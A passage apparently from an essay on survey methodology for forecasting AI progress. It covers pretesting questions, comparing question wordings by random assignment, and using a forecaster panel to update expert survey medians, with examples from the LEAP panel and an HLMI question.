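A panel can also try out the questions before a large survey. Hanea and Nane recommend consulting a couple of experts when writing test questions, then leaving those experts out of the panel because they have seen the answers. Survey organisers could ask a few people to explain in their own words what the numbers they gave mean. That might have caught the problems with LEAP's scenario question that came out after Bouchard's criticism.

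Large surveys are much better for testing the wording of a question. To compare two versions, organisers assign people to them at random, and errors that everyone shares cancel out of the difference. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, giving each version to four people would produce a standard error of about 24 years in the difference, too large to detect the 17-year effect in the 2023 survey. With about 860 people in each group, roughly the number who answered the HLMI question, the standard error would be about 1.6 years.

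A panel can track how opinions change between surveys. Suppose panel members and survey respondents answer the same question at the same time, and their median answers are 2040 and 2050. If the panel's median is 2034 two years later, moving the survey's median six years earlier too gives 2044. This estimate uses only the change in the panel's median, so a panel that is always ten years too early doesn't make the estimate too early.

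The method requires the panel to react to news as the survey's respondents would. LEAP suggests that a panel drawn from a different group may not. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as experts', while the public's barely changed. Using superforecasters to update a survey of AI experts would therefore have exaggerated the change in the experts' views. A panel used to update a survey should be a sample of the people who took it, even if a different group would forecast better.
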